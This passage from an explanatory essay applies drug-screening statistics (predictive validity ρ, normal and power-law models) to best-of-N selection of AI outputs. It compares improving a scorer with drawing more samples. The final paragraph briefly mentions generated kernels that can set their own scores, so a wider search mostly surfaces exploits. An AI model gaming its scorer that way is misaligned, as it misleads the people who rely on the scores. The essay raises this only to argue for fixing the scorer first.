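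Their answer centers on predictive validity, the correlation ρ between a candidate's score in a screen and its later success in people. They suspect that the average ρ has declined, partly because the most valid screens led to good treatments and were then no longer needed. They modeled score and outcome as correlated normal variables and calculated the share of candidates passing a screen that are truly good. When good candidates are rare (one in 100 or one in 100,000), raising ρ by 0.1 often helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. When ρ was very low, extra screening hardly helped.

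Running several mediocre screens in a row is a weak substitute for one good screen. In one example, a tenth of the candidates are good and each screen passes the top tenth. A single screen with a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with the outcome has to test 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Two screens with ρ = 0.7 need 33, and three with ρ = 0.6 need 70. The screens are as strongly correlated with each other as with the outcome, so they share many of their mistakes.

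In the same model, if value and error are both normal, the expected true value of the best-of-N winner is ρ times that of the truly best of the N outputs. The table gives the winner's expected true value in standard deviations above the average output.

| Correlation of score and value | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
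| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

With 10,000 outputs, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected value of the selected output as much as drawing about 30 times as many outputs. The model mentioned in the first section agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of research proposals. If we treat the researchers' preferences as true value, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, because two correlated normals rank a random pair the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Using this model to select from a million proposals would do no better than using a judge with ρ = 0.6 to select from a hundred.

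These figures depend on the normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. Under a power law, drawing more outputs can be more worthwhile than improving the scorer. In the earlier example, V is Pareto with α = 2 and the scorer multiplies each value by an independent lognormal factor with σ = 1. A perfect scorer would make the winner about 65% more valuable, but so would drawing 2.7 times as many outputs. If value and error are instead normal and ρ is 0.5, a perfect scorer doubles the winner's expected value at N = 10,000, and matching that with the imperfect scorer would take about 10^14 outputs.

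When value follows a power law, a user can often accept a scorer that is usually wrong by a factor of two or three and spend the money on more outputs rather than on a better scorer. This doesn't work when outputs can exploit the scorer. If one kernel in 30 can set its own score, a larger search mostly finds more exploits, however valuable the best legitimate kernel is, so the user has to fix the scorer first.
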